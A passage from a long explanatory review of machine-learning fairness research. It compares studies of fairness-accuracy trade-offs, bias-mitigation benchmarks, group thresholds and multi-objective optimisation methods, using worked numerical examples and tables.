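| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

Equal weights did not produce equal concessions. Metrics of the kind the safety advocates prefer were already at about 0.70 to 0.73 before any fairness training, so the safety advocates gained nothing from the "balanced" model, while the civil rights side gained a great deal. People negotiating over weights would need to see results like these, because the weights alone are misleading.

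The accuracy figures also need caution. Fairkit-learn's models reached only 63 to 68 percent on COMPAS data, so a score above 90 percent may mean the inputs revealed the outcome. More importantly, no advocate or organisation took part. Rahman and colleagues inferred the preferences from published work and left user studies for later.

Gupta and colleagues apply the idea to the effects of decisions. Like Wilms and Heitz, they value each outcome separately for the decision-maker and for the people affected. A "social planner" then judges how the benefit is shared. An egalitarian planner looks at differences between groups, while a Rawlsian planner looks at the worst-off group. Stakeholders see the possible compromises before they choose a decision rule.

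In tests on lending, hiring and sepsis data, only the rule for turning the model's predictions into decisions changed. On German credit records, the best rules for accuracy and equal opportunity were often poor compromises between profit and the fair sharing of benefits. With separate rules for men and women, the lender could keep about 98 percent of its maximum gain under the Rawlsian planner, but less than 75 percent under the egalitarian planner if that planner allowed no inequality.

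Gupta and colleagues also tried rules with some randomness, under which an applicant near the threshold gets a probability of approval instead of a definite answer. To compare kinds of rule, they measured how much of the area between the worst and best results each frontier covered, with 1 as the ideal. These are the egalitarian results on new data:

| Dataset | One threshold for all | One random rule for all | Threshold per group | Random rule per group |
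|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Randomness widened the range of choices considerably in some cases, but not at all for sepsis when all groups shared one rule. It made almost no difference in any case under the Rawlsian view. Separate rules for each group had a much larger effect, but they are the most likely to be illegal.

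Here too, the researchers set the benefits themselves or took them from earlier work, without asking borrowers or patients. Gupta and colleagues consider ordinary fairness metrics incomplete but not flawed, and their method resembles the first camp's frontier, with better measures on its axes. The method gives affected people a way to take part in the choice, but it doesn't resolve Selbst and colleagues' question of whether to build the system at all.

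### What would separate the three views

If people's judgements of fairness consistently followed one metric, the third camp's argument would be much weaker. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer prediction systems for two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88 percent accurate and one trained only on race B was 78 percent accurate. Participants rated three combined systems: one with 88 percent accuracy for both races, one with 83 percent for both, and one that kept 88 percent for race A and 78 percent for race B.

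Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead was statistically significant over the averaged system but weaker over the system that gave both races the higher accuracy. Participants showed no significant preference for keeping the gap when the better-served race also had more training data, which could explain its advantage.

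Group metrics give the same number whatever caused a gap, so these answers support the third camp. They are also hard to reconcile with minimax fairness, since participants tended to prefer leaving race B at 78 percent to raising it to 88 percent without making race A worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants may have anchored on the figures they saw first. Most participants had a technical background, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey passed all the checks. Even a firm result would describe what people think is fair, which may not be what is just. If causes affect judgements in a regular way, a developer could also write a metric that takes them into account.

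The camps also disagree about whether changing the decision process does more than changing the model. Gupta and colleagues showed that a new decision rule can matter a great deal while the model stays the same, but they did not compare this with retraining the model, and a threshold is a small part of what the third camp wants to change. A direct test would give some hospitals a model with a smaller gap, have others keep the old model but add follow-up care, and compare their patients' health. If patients did as well with the new model as with the added care, there would be little reason to prefer the third camp's approach in that setting.

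## Whether accuracy falls on real data when group gaps are reduced

Experiments can test the disagreement between the first two camps. If closing gaps between groups strongly conflicts with accuracy, models should become clearly less accurate when developers close a gap on real data. If most of the apparent conflict comes from bad labels and incomplete search, the loss should be small.

### Programmes with too few places

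Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy in four problems. Three came from their work with governments, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects.

| Problem | What the model predicts | Base rate | Places | Groups |
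|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 people | Race |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious violation within a year | 43% | 500 properties | Neighbourhood income |
| School dropout in El Salvador | Student doesn't return next year | 25% | 10,000 students | Over-age for their grade, or not |
| Classroom crowdfunding in the US | Project not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 projects | School poverty |

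Each programme can help only a fixed number of people, so the model ranks everyone by risk and the programme takes those at the top. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore measured precision among the people selected. They measured fairness by comparing true positive rates, the share of people in need in each group whom the programme reached. To close the gap, they gave each group its own threshold and kept the total number of places the same. They set the thresholds on one period's data and measured the results on a later period, as a real programme would have to.

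Before the adjustment, the true positive rate in Johnson County was 50 percent higher for white people than for everyone else, and the disparity among Salvadoran students reached 250 percent. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems.

The fixed number of places helps to explain this, because closing the gap means swapping people near the cut-off. Suppose 50 of 500 places move from group A to group B, and the people who lose a place have a 50 percent chance of needing it, compared with 45 percent for those who gain one. The programme then reaches 2.5 fewer people in need on average, and precision falls by half a percentage point. When places are scarce, the cut-off is high in the ranking, and many people just below it also need help. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their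 result, and they expect larger losses where places are less scarce. But when they varied the number of places in Johnson County, precision was always almost the same with and without the adjustment.

Measuring precision did not hide a loss, because precision is more sensitive than accuracy to mistakes in who is selected. In a population of 10,000, five fewer correct choices among 500 people lower precision by one point but accuracy by only 0.1 points. A bigger concern is how few people these programmes reach. About 75,000 of the 300,000 students in a typical Salvadoran cohort would drop out. The model was right about twice as often as chance, so its 10,000 places would reach roughly 5,000 of them, or 7 percent. At that level, even with equal true positive rates, the programme misses nearly all the students who would drop out in both groups.

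These results support the second camp's claim that the loss is often small, but they give less support to its remedy of searching among unadjusted models for a fair one. In a detailed test in Johnson County, that search would have failed because every unadjusted model had a significant racial disparity. A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did no better than adjusting a single model. It did worse for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11 percent of the population, probably because there were too few of them to choose a model reliably. Setting a separate threshold for each group did work, but the law may not allow a lender to do this.

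### More features and more data

Developers can also give the model more information instead of changing thresholds. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that adding features improved accuracy and increased fairness by an average of 38 percent. Adding more training cases did not improve fairness, and could make it worse if the model had too few features.

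Kearns's college example suggests that more records won't necessarily reduce group gaps. Data on another 10,000 applicants would help the college place its single dividing line more precisely, but the college would still reject the same qualified people. More features don't guarantee smaller gaps either, since the Johnson County models used 3,465 and still had large disparities before the adjustment.

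The largest test of extra features is the property tax study by Smith and colleagues, which covers 26 million home sales in 95 percent of US counties. Accuracy and fairness nearly always improved together, because a model with few features values homes too close to the local average. Better features spread the valuations out, which reduces both the errors and the unfairness.

Smith and colleagues also worked out when this would fail. For two models with the same average valuation, and with prices in logarithms, the change in fairness is proportional to

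change in the variance of the valuations − change in mean squared error

Suppose a new model lowers the error by 0.04. If the variance rises by 0.02, the change in variance minus the change in error is 0.06, and the tax becomes fairer. If the variance falls by 0.06, the difference is −0.02, so the tax becomes less fair even though the model is more accurate. A trade-off between accuracy and fairness is possible in property tax, but it was rare in practice.

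Accuracy and fairness are easier to improve together in property valuation because perfectly accurate valuations are also perfectly fair, and because many assessors started well short of the best achievable combination of the two. When fairness means demographic parity, even perfectly accurate predictions can be unfair. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 16 percent of assessors' offices used regression models. They expect similar results for other taxes on wealth, but warn that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use good models.

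However, after Smith and colleagues added census data to existing valuations, 1,381 of 1,619 counties showed no significant change in both measures. They also improved accuracy rather than forcing a gap to close, and found that fairness usually improved too. This is encouraging for a developer with a poor model, but it doesn't show what happens when someone imposes a fairness constraint on a good one.

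### A baseline that any method should beat

Mitigation methods do impose such constraints. To judge one, a developer needs to know whether it narrowed the gap cleverly or just damaged the model. Any model becomes "fair" on many metrics if it gives everybody the same answer. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, turned this into a test:

1. Take the original model's decisions, pick 10 percent of them at random, and replace each with the most common outcome in the data.
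2. Do the same with 20 percent, 30 percent and so on, until every decision is the same.
3. Plot the group gap and the accuracy at each step, and join the points.
4. Plot the mitigation method on the same chart. If it narrows the gap but is less accurate than the line at the same gap, random damage would have done better.

The first hypothetical lender had an accuracy of 79 percent and a selection gap of 0.30. Half of its applicants would repay, so declining everyone is as accurate as approving everyone, and "decline" can serve as the constant answer here.

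| Decisions replaced | Selection gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 79.0% |
| 10% | 0.27 | 76.1% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 64.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 50.0% |

The 20 extra loans reduced the gap to 0.10 with an accuracy of 77 percent. At that gap, the line is at about 60 percent, so the loans pass easily. But this is a very weak test, because the lender would also have passed, with an accuracy of about 74 percent, if it had picked those 20 people at random from the group B applicants it had declined.

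Even so, mitigation often produced poor results, in 49 percent of cases when Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied methods. In 15 percent of cases, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was worse than the baseline. In another 34 percent, the model became less accurate and the gap between groups grew.

The baseline doesn't work for methods that aim at equal accuracy, because replacing decisions at random widens the gap in error rates. If the lender declines everyone, it is wrong about 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so the gap rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

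### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods, 15 of them from AIF360, on eight tasks and seven kinds of model, and repeated each combination 50 times. Accuracy fell significantly in 66 percent of the combinations. Averaged over 11 performance measures, including precision and recall, performance fell significantly in 53 percent.

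The methods significantly narrowed the selection gap in only 59 percent of combinations, the true positive rate gap in 52 percent and the gap in error rates in 24 percent. Both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of the runs that Chen and colleagues compared with Fairea's baseline.

Accuracy usually fell, as the first camp would expect, but these results don't show that it fell by much. A "significant" fall here is one that was consistent across the 50 runs, and a consistent fall can be tiny. The "large" effects that Chen and colleagues report can also be tiny, because they measure size relative to the variation between runs. If accuracy normally varies by half a point from run to run, a fall of 0.4 points counts as large. Their percentages are therefore compatible with Rodolfa and colleagues' finding that the loss was less than a point.

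In the runs where both measures got worse, the method failed and a developer could have done better by leaving the model unchanged, so these runs aren't evidence of a trade-off.

Results varied greatly by method. Reweighing improved both measures or beat the baseline in 77 percent of runs, compared with 13 percent for one version of calibrated equalised odds. A third method, which rewrites the data to hide group membership, narrowed gaps more often than any other but caused a large fall in performance in 89 percent of scenarios. The method that most often came first did so in only 30 percent of scenarios.

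A method can also succeed on the metric it targets but fail on another. Reject option classification changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When Chen and colleagues set it to equalise selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the selection rate gap in only 1.3 percent of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average odds gap in 22.6 percent. Whether a method works therefore depends on first choosing the right metric, as the third camp would expect.

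### One accurate model with several thresholds

If many methods reduce accuracy more than necessary, it is more useful to measure how accurate the best available method can be at each level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt (2023) did this in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by training 11,000 models on six datasets. Most of the data came from a US Census Bureau survey, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage for people in four racial groups.

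They thought earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers often compared a new method that only partly closed the gap between groups to threshold adjustment that closed it completely, which is harder. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better just because its model predicted more accurately.

Cruz and Hardt addressed the second problem with a method they call unprocessing. They took a model trained to be fair and chose the threshold for each group that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This showed how good the model's underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its group thresholds to reach every level of equalised odds, from no constraint to full equality.

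On every dataset, this model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The comparison included methods from AIF360 and Fairlearn, with 50 settings each. At least for tabular data, the result contradicts Sakata and Fukuchi's warning that later adjustments often give a worse compromise. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

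Some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary training did. In three of the five census tasks, the model with the best underlying scores was trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that this may be because some of these methods use much more computing power, which would weaken the result's support for the second camp. Training with one of them took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model. A fair comparison would give the ordinary model the same resources.

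A trade-off between accuracy and smaller group gaps still remained. The adjusted thresholds traced a frontier, which fits Wilms and Heitz's theorem that the choice of algorithm can't move it. Full equalised odds can be especially damaging, because it may require random decisions that are less accurate than they could be for every group but one. In one example, allowing a gap of 0.05 meant that the best solution no longer needed randomness.

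Rodolfa and colleagues also used group thresholds but found almost no loss, because they equalised only the true positive rate, mostly between two groups, and kept the number of people selected fixed. Cruz and Hardt equalised two rates across four groups. When they repeated the experiment with only black and white people, the most accurate income model had a gap of 0.16 instead of 0.38, so there was much less to correct. The two studies are therefore consistent, because the loss depends heavily on which measures a developer equalises and across how many groups.

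### The same three datasets

Much of this research relies on a few old datasets. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of fairness papers use three or fewer, and six of their own eight tasks come from the three most popular:

| Dataset | Size in Chen and colleagues' study | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census, 1994) | 45,222 | The task is to guess whether someone earns over $50,000, which is not a decision anyone has to make |
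| COMPAS (Broward County) | 6,167 | Errors in how the data were gathered, and inputs that can reveal the outcome |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Loans from 1973 to 1975, with coding errors that make it impossible to recover a borrower's sex |

Because of the last problem, nobody can know whether comparisons between men and women in the German Credit data are really between men and women. One of Chen and colleagues' eight tasks makes this comparison, and so do some of Gupta and colleagues' lending results. Cruz and Hardt refused to use either COMPAS or German Credit for these reasons.

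Chen and colleagues wanted to test software in actual use, but its owners rarely release the data or code because of privacy and legal concerns, which gives researchers a practical excuse for relying on old data. Rodolfa and colleagues avoided this problem by working directly with governments, but as a result outsiders can fully reproduce only the crowdfunding results.

Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) also note in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers usually compare a new method with a small set of established ones, most of them from 2016 to 2019. A new method can therefore look like progress when it has only beaten weak methods on familiar data.

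Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, responded with FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that loads and prepares them in a standard way. They paired the datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 scenarios. They then trained 5,440 models to test seven methods and an ordinary model on five random splits of each scenario.

Many of the changes were tiny, at 0.01 or less. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because a method can preserve accuracy by barely changing the model, which also leaves it no fairer. Where the changes were larger, fairness gains often came with a loss of performance. On this broader evidence, the first camp is right that the trade-off is common, though not universal.

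The ranking of the methods changed considerably between scenarios. Simson and colleagues looked for characteristics of the data that predict how much each method changes the equalised odds gap. One that mattered for every method was how easily the other features reveal a person's group. Menon and Williamson's theory suggests that this also affects how much accuracy is lost, so measuring it first could help a developer choose a method.

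FairGround is limited because nearly 60 percent of its datasets come from the US and the experiment reduced each protected attribute to two groups, a majority and a minority. A method that helped one ethnic minority and harmed another could therefore appear to have no effect.

### Lucky splits and biased labels

Developers usually keep part of the data for testing, and a different random split can change the result. A 30 percent test set from German Credit contains 300 people. An accuracy of 75 percent on that sample has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and the margins for each group are wider. A single split of that size therefore can't show whether a method reduced accuracy by one point. The test set in Cruz and Hardt's income data has about 320,000 people, and the margin is under 0.2 points.

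Repeating the split, as Chen and colleagues did 50 times, shows how much the results vary, but it doesn't make a small dataset larger or show whether a method will still work next year. Rodolfa and colleagues' tests on later periods are better evidence of whether a method will keep working, because applicants, policies and staff change over time.

Neither a larger dataset nor a later test corrects biased labels. The outcome in Johnson County was a jail booking, which depends on the police as well as the person. The adjustment's real effect on accuracy could therefore be a larger loss than the one measured, a smaller loss, or a gain.

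*ABCFair* (2024) offers a way to test this. Its benchmark includes a dataset with two sets of labels, one more biased than the other. Each method is trained on the more biased labels, as it would be in practice, and scored on the less biased ones. If an apparent loss of accuracy disappears under the less biased labels, it was due to bias in the original labels. Such datasets are rare and often small, but some organisations could create their own. San Jose, for example, could send inspectors to a random sample of buildings without telling them the model's predictions, then score both the original and the adjusted model against what the inspectors found.

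## Whether multi-objective optimisation finds better compromises that hold on new data

Cruz and Hardt's group thresholds are hard to beat on tabular data, but the law often forbids them, and they can't improve the underlying model. De Martino and Palomba want developers to use multi-objective optimisation instead, which searches for models using two or more goals at once. The search is worth the effort only if it finds models that simpler methods miss and those models are still better for people who were not in the data.

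### Weights and limits

The simplest method is the weighted sum. The developer picks a weight λ, and training minimises

error + λ × gap

Repeating this with different values of λ should trace the Pareto frontier, but it can miss part of it. Suppose three models are available:

| Model | Error | Gap | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
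| 2 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.314 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

All three models are on the frontier, because none is at least as good as another on both measures. But Model 2 beats Model 1 only when λ is above 0.55, and beats Model 3 only when λ is below 0.44, so no weight gives it the best score of the three. A manager who could accept an error of 0.26 but not 0.30 would therefore not find Model 2 by changing the weight.

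*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) cites a theorem that weighted sums can reach the whole frontier when every objective is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips) and at least one is strictly convex. The training losses of logistic regression meet this condition, but those of neural networks generally don't, and neither do group gaps.

The alternative is to minimise error under a limit on the gap. A limit of 0.10 selects Model 2 at once. A limit is also easier to discuss with people who don't train models, since a manager would understand "approval rates within ten points of each other" but not "λ = 0.5".

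Google's TFCO library lets developers write such limits for almost any rate. Zaldivar (2020), in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, describes a model that flags toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages. Only 1.3 percent of the comments mentioned sexuality, and many of those were toxic, so an unconstrained model treated mentions of the topic as a sign of toxicity. The team limited the false positive rate for four sensitive topics and kept almost the same accuracy. Because few comments covered these topics, the team enforced the limits on a rebalanced dataset with more comments from each group, and minimised error on the original data.

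Too many fairness constraints can make a model worse. Zaldivar gives the example of a simple model that must equalise both true and false positive rates across two groups. It can do so only by giving both groups very high false positive rates or very low true positive rates.

### A limit as a series of training runs

Most training software can't enforce a limit on a gap, but it can give some training cases more weight than others. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use this to turn a limit into a series of ordinary training runs. Fairlearn includes their method, which works like this for demographic parity:

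1. Train an ordinary model and compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
2. Put a price on each deviation that exceeds the limit, and raise it while the deviation lasts.
3. Convert the prices into weights on the training cases, and train again.
4. Repeat until neither new prices nor a new model would change the result much.
5. Keep all the models, and pick one at random for each decision.

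Suppose two groups are the same size, group A's selection rate is above the overall rate and group B's is below it, and the method has put a price of 0.05 on each of these two deviations. Their formula then gives these weights:

| Training case | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 1 | 0.9 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1 | 1.1 |
| Group B, repaid | 1 | 1.1 |
| Group B, defaulted | 1 | 0.9 |

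Defaults now count for more in group A and repayments for more in group B, so the next model is stricter with A and more lenient with B. If the model may use each applicant's group and estimates every probability correctly, these weights have the same effect as thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45, which halved the second invented lender's gap. But the method needs the protected attribute only during training, whereas group thresholds need it for every decision.

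The random choice in step 5 improves the frontier. If a lender uses Model 1 for a random 40 percent of its decisions and Model 3 for the rest, its expected error is 0.26 and its expected gap is 0.08, which is better than Model 2. However, some applicants are then turned down by chance. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a version that tries a grid of penalty weights and returns a single model. This takes little computation with two groups. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, so trying 20 values in each dimension would take 8,000 or 64 million training runs, respectively.

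Agarwal and colleagues tested the randomised version of their method on four datasets, holding out a quarter of each as test data. It matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and threshold adjustment, within the margin of error. Reweighting often left a large gap between groups, while threshold adjustment closed the gap but sometimes caused more errors than their method. Cruz and Hardt later compared threshold adjustment with this method on equal terms and found that threshold adjustment did at least as well.

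The method's limit applies to the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, so with a limit of 0.05, one group can be 0.05 above the overall rate and another 0.05 below. Defrance and colleagues point out that in AIF360's version the gap between two groups can therefore be twice the limit the user set.

### Gradients, evolution and educated guesses

Multi-gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in ways that improve every objective at once. Suppose a small increase in one parameter would reduce the model's error by 3 units and widen the fairness gap by 1, while the same increase in another parameter would add 1 unit of error and narrow the gap by 3. Increasing both reduces the error and the gap by 2 each. The method repeats such steps until any small change that improves one objective worsens another. It then stops, though a better model may exist with parameter values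 it hasn't tried.

Group gaps are hard to minimise with gradient-based methods because they depend on counts of decisions. A tiny change in a parameter usually changes no decision, so the gradient is usually zero. Developers replace the gap with a smooth substitute, such as the difference between the groups' average scores, but the substitute can shrink while the real gap stays the same.

Evolutionary search does not need gradients. It starts with a population of models, combines and randomly alters them, keeps those that no other model dominates, and repeats. In *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues applied NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm, to the 1,000 German Credit records. They evolved the weights of a logistic regression over 50,000 iterations, once for each of six fairness metrics. They found a clear trade-off for only one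 metric, the false positive rate, where raising accuracy from 70 to 72 percent widened the gap between groups from zero to 7 points. The gap in selection rates never exceeded 2 points, compared with an average of 12 for an ordinary logistic regression.

This is not strong support for the view that many trade-offs disappear after a proper search, because 50,000 iterations on 1,000 records could easily produce good results by chance. Chowdhry and colleagues don't say whether they tested the final models on records that the search had not used. They also did not compare the method with others.

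Bayesian search tunes a model's hyperparameters. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict which untried settings are likely to do well, tries one, and updates the predictions. With two objectives, it can choose the settings predicted to extend the frontier most. This saves time when each training run is slow.

Any multi-objective search should first beat random search, which is a strong baseline. Sixty settings picked at random have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the best 5 percent, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. If a paper compares an elaborate search only with a single default model, as Chowdhry and colleagues do, any improvement may come from trying many models rather than from the algorithm.

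### One network for the whole curve

Drawing a curve with any of these methods usually means training dozens of models, but Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, train only one. Their neural network takes λ as an extra input and is trained on many random values of it, learning to minimise error plus λ times the smooth gap for all of them. The developer can then enter any λ and get the matching model without further training. The idea comes from an earlier method called You Only Train Once (YOTO).

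They compared it with other methods on four datasets, including photographs and online comments, and counted how many of each method's models were clearly worse than the best achievable:

| Method | Clearly worse models | Training time for one curve |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 40 runs of 100 minutes |
| Adjusting a finished model | 35% | 95 minutes, plus 40 adjustments of 10 minutes |
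| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 21% | 40 runs of 90 minutes |
| A separate network for each λ | 2% | 40 runs of 100 minutes |
| YOTO | 0% | One run of 105 minutes |

The YOTO network is about 40 times as fast as methods that retrain, and nearly five times as fast as adjusting a finished model. The zero in the last row means little, because Taufiq and colleagues used the YOTO network to estimate what was achievable. The 2 percent for separate networks is more informative, since it suggests that one network can replace 40 with little loss.

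### Comparing frontiers by area

Frontiers often cross, so it isn't obvious which of two is better. Hypervolume reduces each frontier to a single number, the size of the region its models dominate, measured from a deliberately bad reference point. With two objectives, this region is an area. If the reference point for the three models above has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 0.30, Models 1 and 3 together dominate an area of 0.040, and adding Model 2 raises it to 0.0444. If a method finds Models 1 and 3 but misses Model 2, its hypervolume is therefore about a tenth smaller.

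The area each model contributes depends on the reference point. With a reference point of 0.30 and 0.20, Models 1 and 3 would lie on the edges and add no area, so Model 2 would account for all of it.

Sakata and Fukuchi used hypervolume to compare five methods on test data, averaged over five runs. FairBayes sets simple group thresholds. GFB is their own method, which trains a model specifically so that thresholds will work well on it later. Higher is better:

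| Dataset | Multi-gradient (EPO) | Bilevel (FairBiNN) | YOTO | Thresholds (FairBayes) | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace (photos) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Simple thresholds beat the multi-gradient method on one of four datasets and the bilevel method on two. They also produced fewer bad models, which Sakata and Fukuchi measured with an inverted hypervolume. This measure starts from an ideal reference point and grows when a method returns poor compromises. Thresholds scored better than both other methods on every dataset, so the more elaborate methods found some excellent models but also some too poor to use.

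YOTO came last on CelebA, UTKFace, Adult and COMPAS, which is hard to reconcile with Taufiq and colleagues' results. Network size may be one reason, since Sakata and Fukuchi note that, in the original work on YOTO, a network had to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones. FairBayes also has the advantage of using each person's group when it makes decisions, which some developers can't lawfully do.

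GFB did better than plain thresholds in every test, but on Adult the difference was 0.016, less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.04. The clearest gain was on celebrity photographs, a kind of data that Cruz and Hardt did not test.

GFB changes where people's scores fall. For the second lender, the most accurate threshold in group A was 0.50 and the one for full parity was 0.60, so the strictness of the fairness requirement affects only people who score between the two. Moving from full parity back towards accuracy gains 0.18 correct decisions for someone with a 59 percent chance of repaying, but only 0.02 for someone with a 51 percent chance. GFB learns features that push these people's scores towards the full-parity threshold, so that relaxing the requirement a little recovers more accuracy. The method handles only two groups and doesn't yet cover equalised odds.

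### Fairness without needless harm to any group

A fairness penalty can make every group worse off, and a chart of total error against the gap between groups won't show this. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data with an increasingly heavy fairness penalty. In all three, the models moved well away from the frontier of errors for men and women, meaning that the error for one sex could have been reduced without raising it for the other.

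Their own method, BADR, prevents this by splitting the problem into two levels. The lower level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses, so its result is always on the frontier between groups. The upper level adjusts the weights to optimise a chosen fairness metric. With two groups, such as men and women, it moves along the frontier between counting only men's errors and counting only women's, and looks for the fairest point.

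Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with four other ways of weighting groups, using samples of the employment data from different US states and years. BADR and minimax fairness gave the fairest models, while training without group weights was worse on every metric. Giving each group equal influence, a common rule of thumb, did not reliably help. They report that BADR did not reduce accuracy on test data.

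However, the comparison did not include group thresholds. Even the fairest point on the curve may have a large gap, because group weights alone can't produce every model. A developer who needs to meet a fixed limit would have to check whether any weighting meets it.

### How uncertain a measured gap is

All of these methods optimise measured gaps, and measured gaps are noisy. Suppose a test set has 50 people in each group who would repay, and the true positive rate is 0.8 in both. The standard error of each rate is

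√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

and the standard error of the difference is √2 times that, or 0.08. The 95 percent interval is 1.96 times the standard error either side, which is about ±0.16. A model with no gap at all could easily show one of 0.10, and a model with a gap of 0.10 could easily show none.

| People who would repay, group A | Group B | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | ±0.16 |
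| 5,000 | 50 | ±0.11 |
| 500 | 500 | ±0.05 |
| 3,100 | 3,100 | ±0.02 |

More data on the larger group barely helps, since most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. The counts also include only people who truly have the outcome, so if one in ten people has a disease, a test set needs about 5,000 people from each group to get an interval of ±0.05.

Noise also makes gaps look larger on average, because a random difference counts as a gap whichever group it favours. Chowdhry and colleagues trained an ordinary model 30 times and found average false positive rates of 0.43 for men and 0.55 for women, a difference of 0.12. But they report an average gap of 0.18, probably because they averaged the size of the gap across runs, ignoring which group it favoured.

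Optimisation pushes the error the other way, making gaps look smaller than they are. If 100 models all have a true gap of 0.10, measured with independent errors and a standard error of 0.03, the smallest measured gap will be about 0.025. In practice developers test all their models on the same people, so the errors are correlated and the effect is weaker, but still present. A frontier consists of the models that came out best, and some of them were lucky. The more models the search tries, the better the frontier looks on the validation data and the further it falls short of those results on new data. Hypervolume has the same weakness, since it counts only the best models.

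The remedy is a final test on fresh data, as in Laufer and colleagues' search, which will show that some of the chosen models are off the frontier. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the excess of their method's gap over its limit on new data shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size, so halving the excess takes four times as many people from the group. *FIFA* (2022) changes how the underlying model trains so that fairness carries over better to new data, and reports a significant improvement when this is combined with Agarwal and colleagues' method.

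### Confidence bands and theoretical limits

Taufiq and colleagues show that a trade-off curve drawn from a single test sample can be misleading. They drew the curve for the same COMPAS model on two test samples, and on one of them the trade-off looked clearly worse for accuracies between 62 and 66 percent.

To solve this, they calculate a band around the curve from data kept out of training. For each λ, they find a lower bound on the network's accuracy and an upper bound on its gap. Suppose they can be 95 percent confident that a model is at least 80 percent accurate and has a gap of at most 0.06. Then the smallest gap possible at 80 percent accuracy can't be more than 0.06, since this model achieves it. If a bank's model has the same accuracy and a gap of 0.12, measured precisely enough, then a model exists that is at least as accurate and has a smaller gap. This argument holds even if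 the network is poor, though the bound is then less strict.

The lower edge of the band is harder to justify, because no amount of test data can show that nobody will ever find a better model. Taufiq and colleagues train two extra models in the ordinary way and move the lower edge down if either beats the network, which happened for 2 of 12 curves. This is a sensible check but not a proof. An auditor could therefore use the band to show that a firm should have done better, but the firm couldn't use it to prove that it had done its best.

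The bands can also be wide. One of the formulas for them, which requires almost no assumptions, gives an accuracy interval of ±4.3 points for 1,000 people.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* estimates the theoretical limit instead of training a network to trace the curve. A soft label is the probability that a person has the outcome, such as 0.7, whereas an ordinary label is 0 or 1. If a person's soft label is *c*, the best possible rule errs on that person with probability min(*c*, 1 − *c*). For three people with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the average error probability is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3, so no rule can have an expected error below 23 percent.

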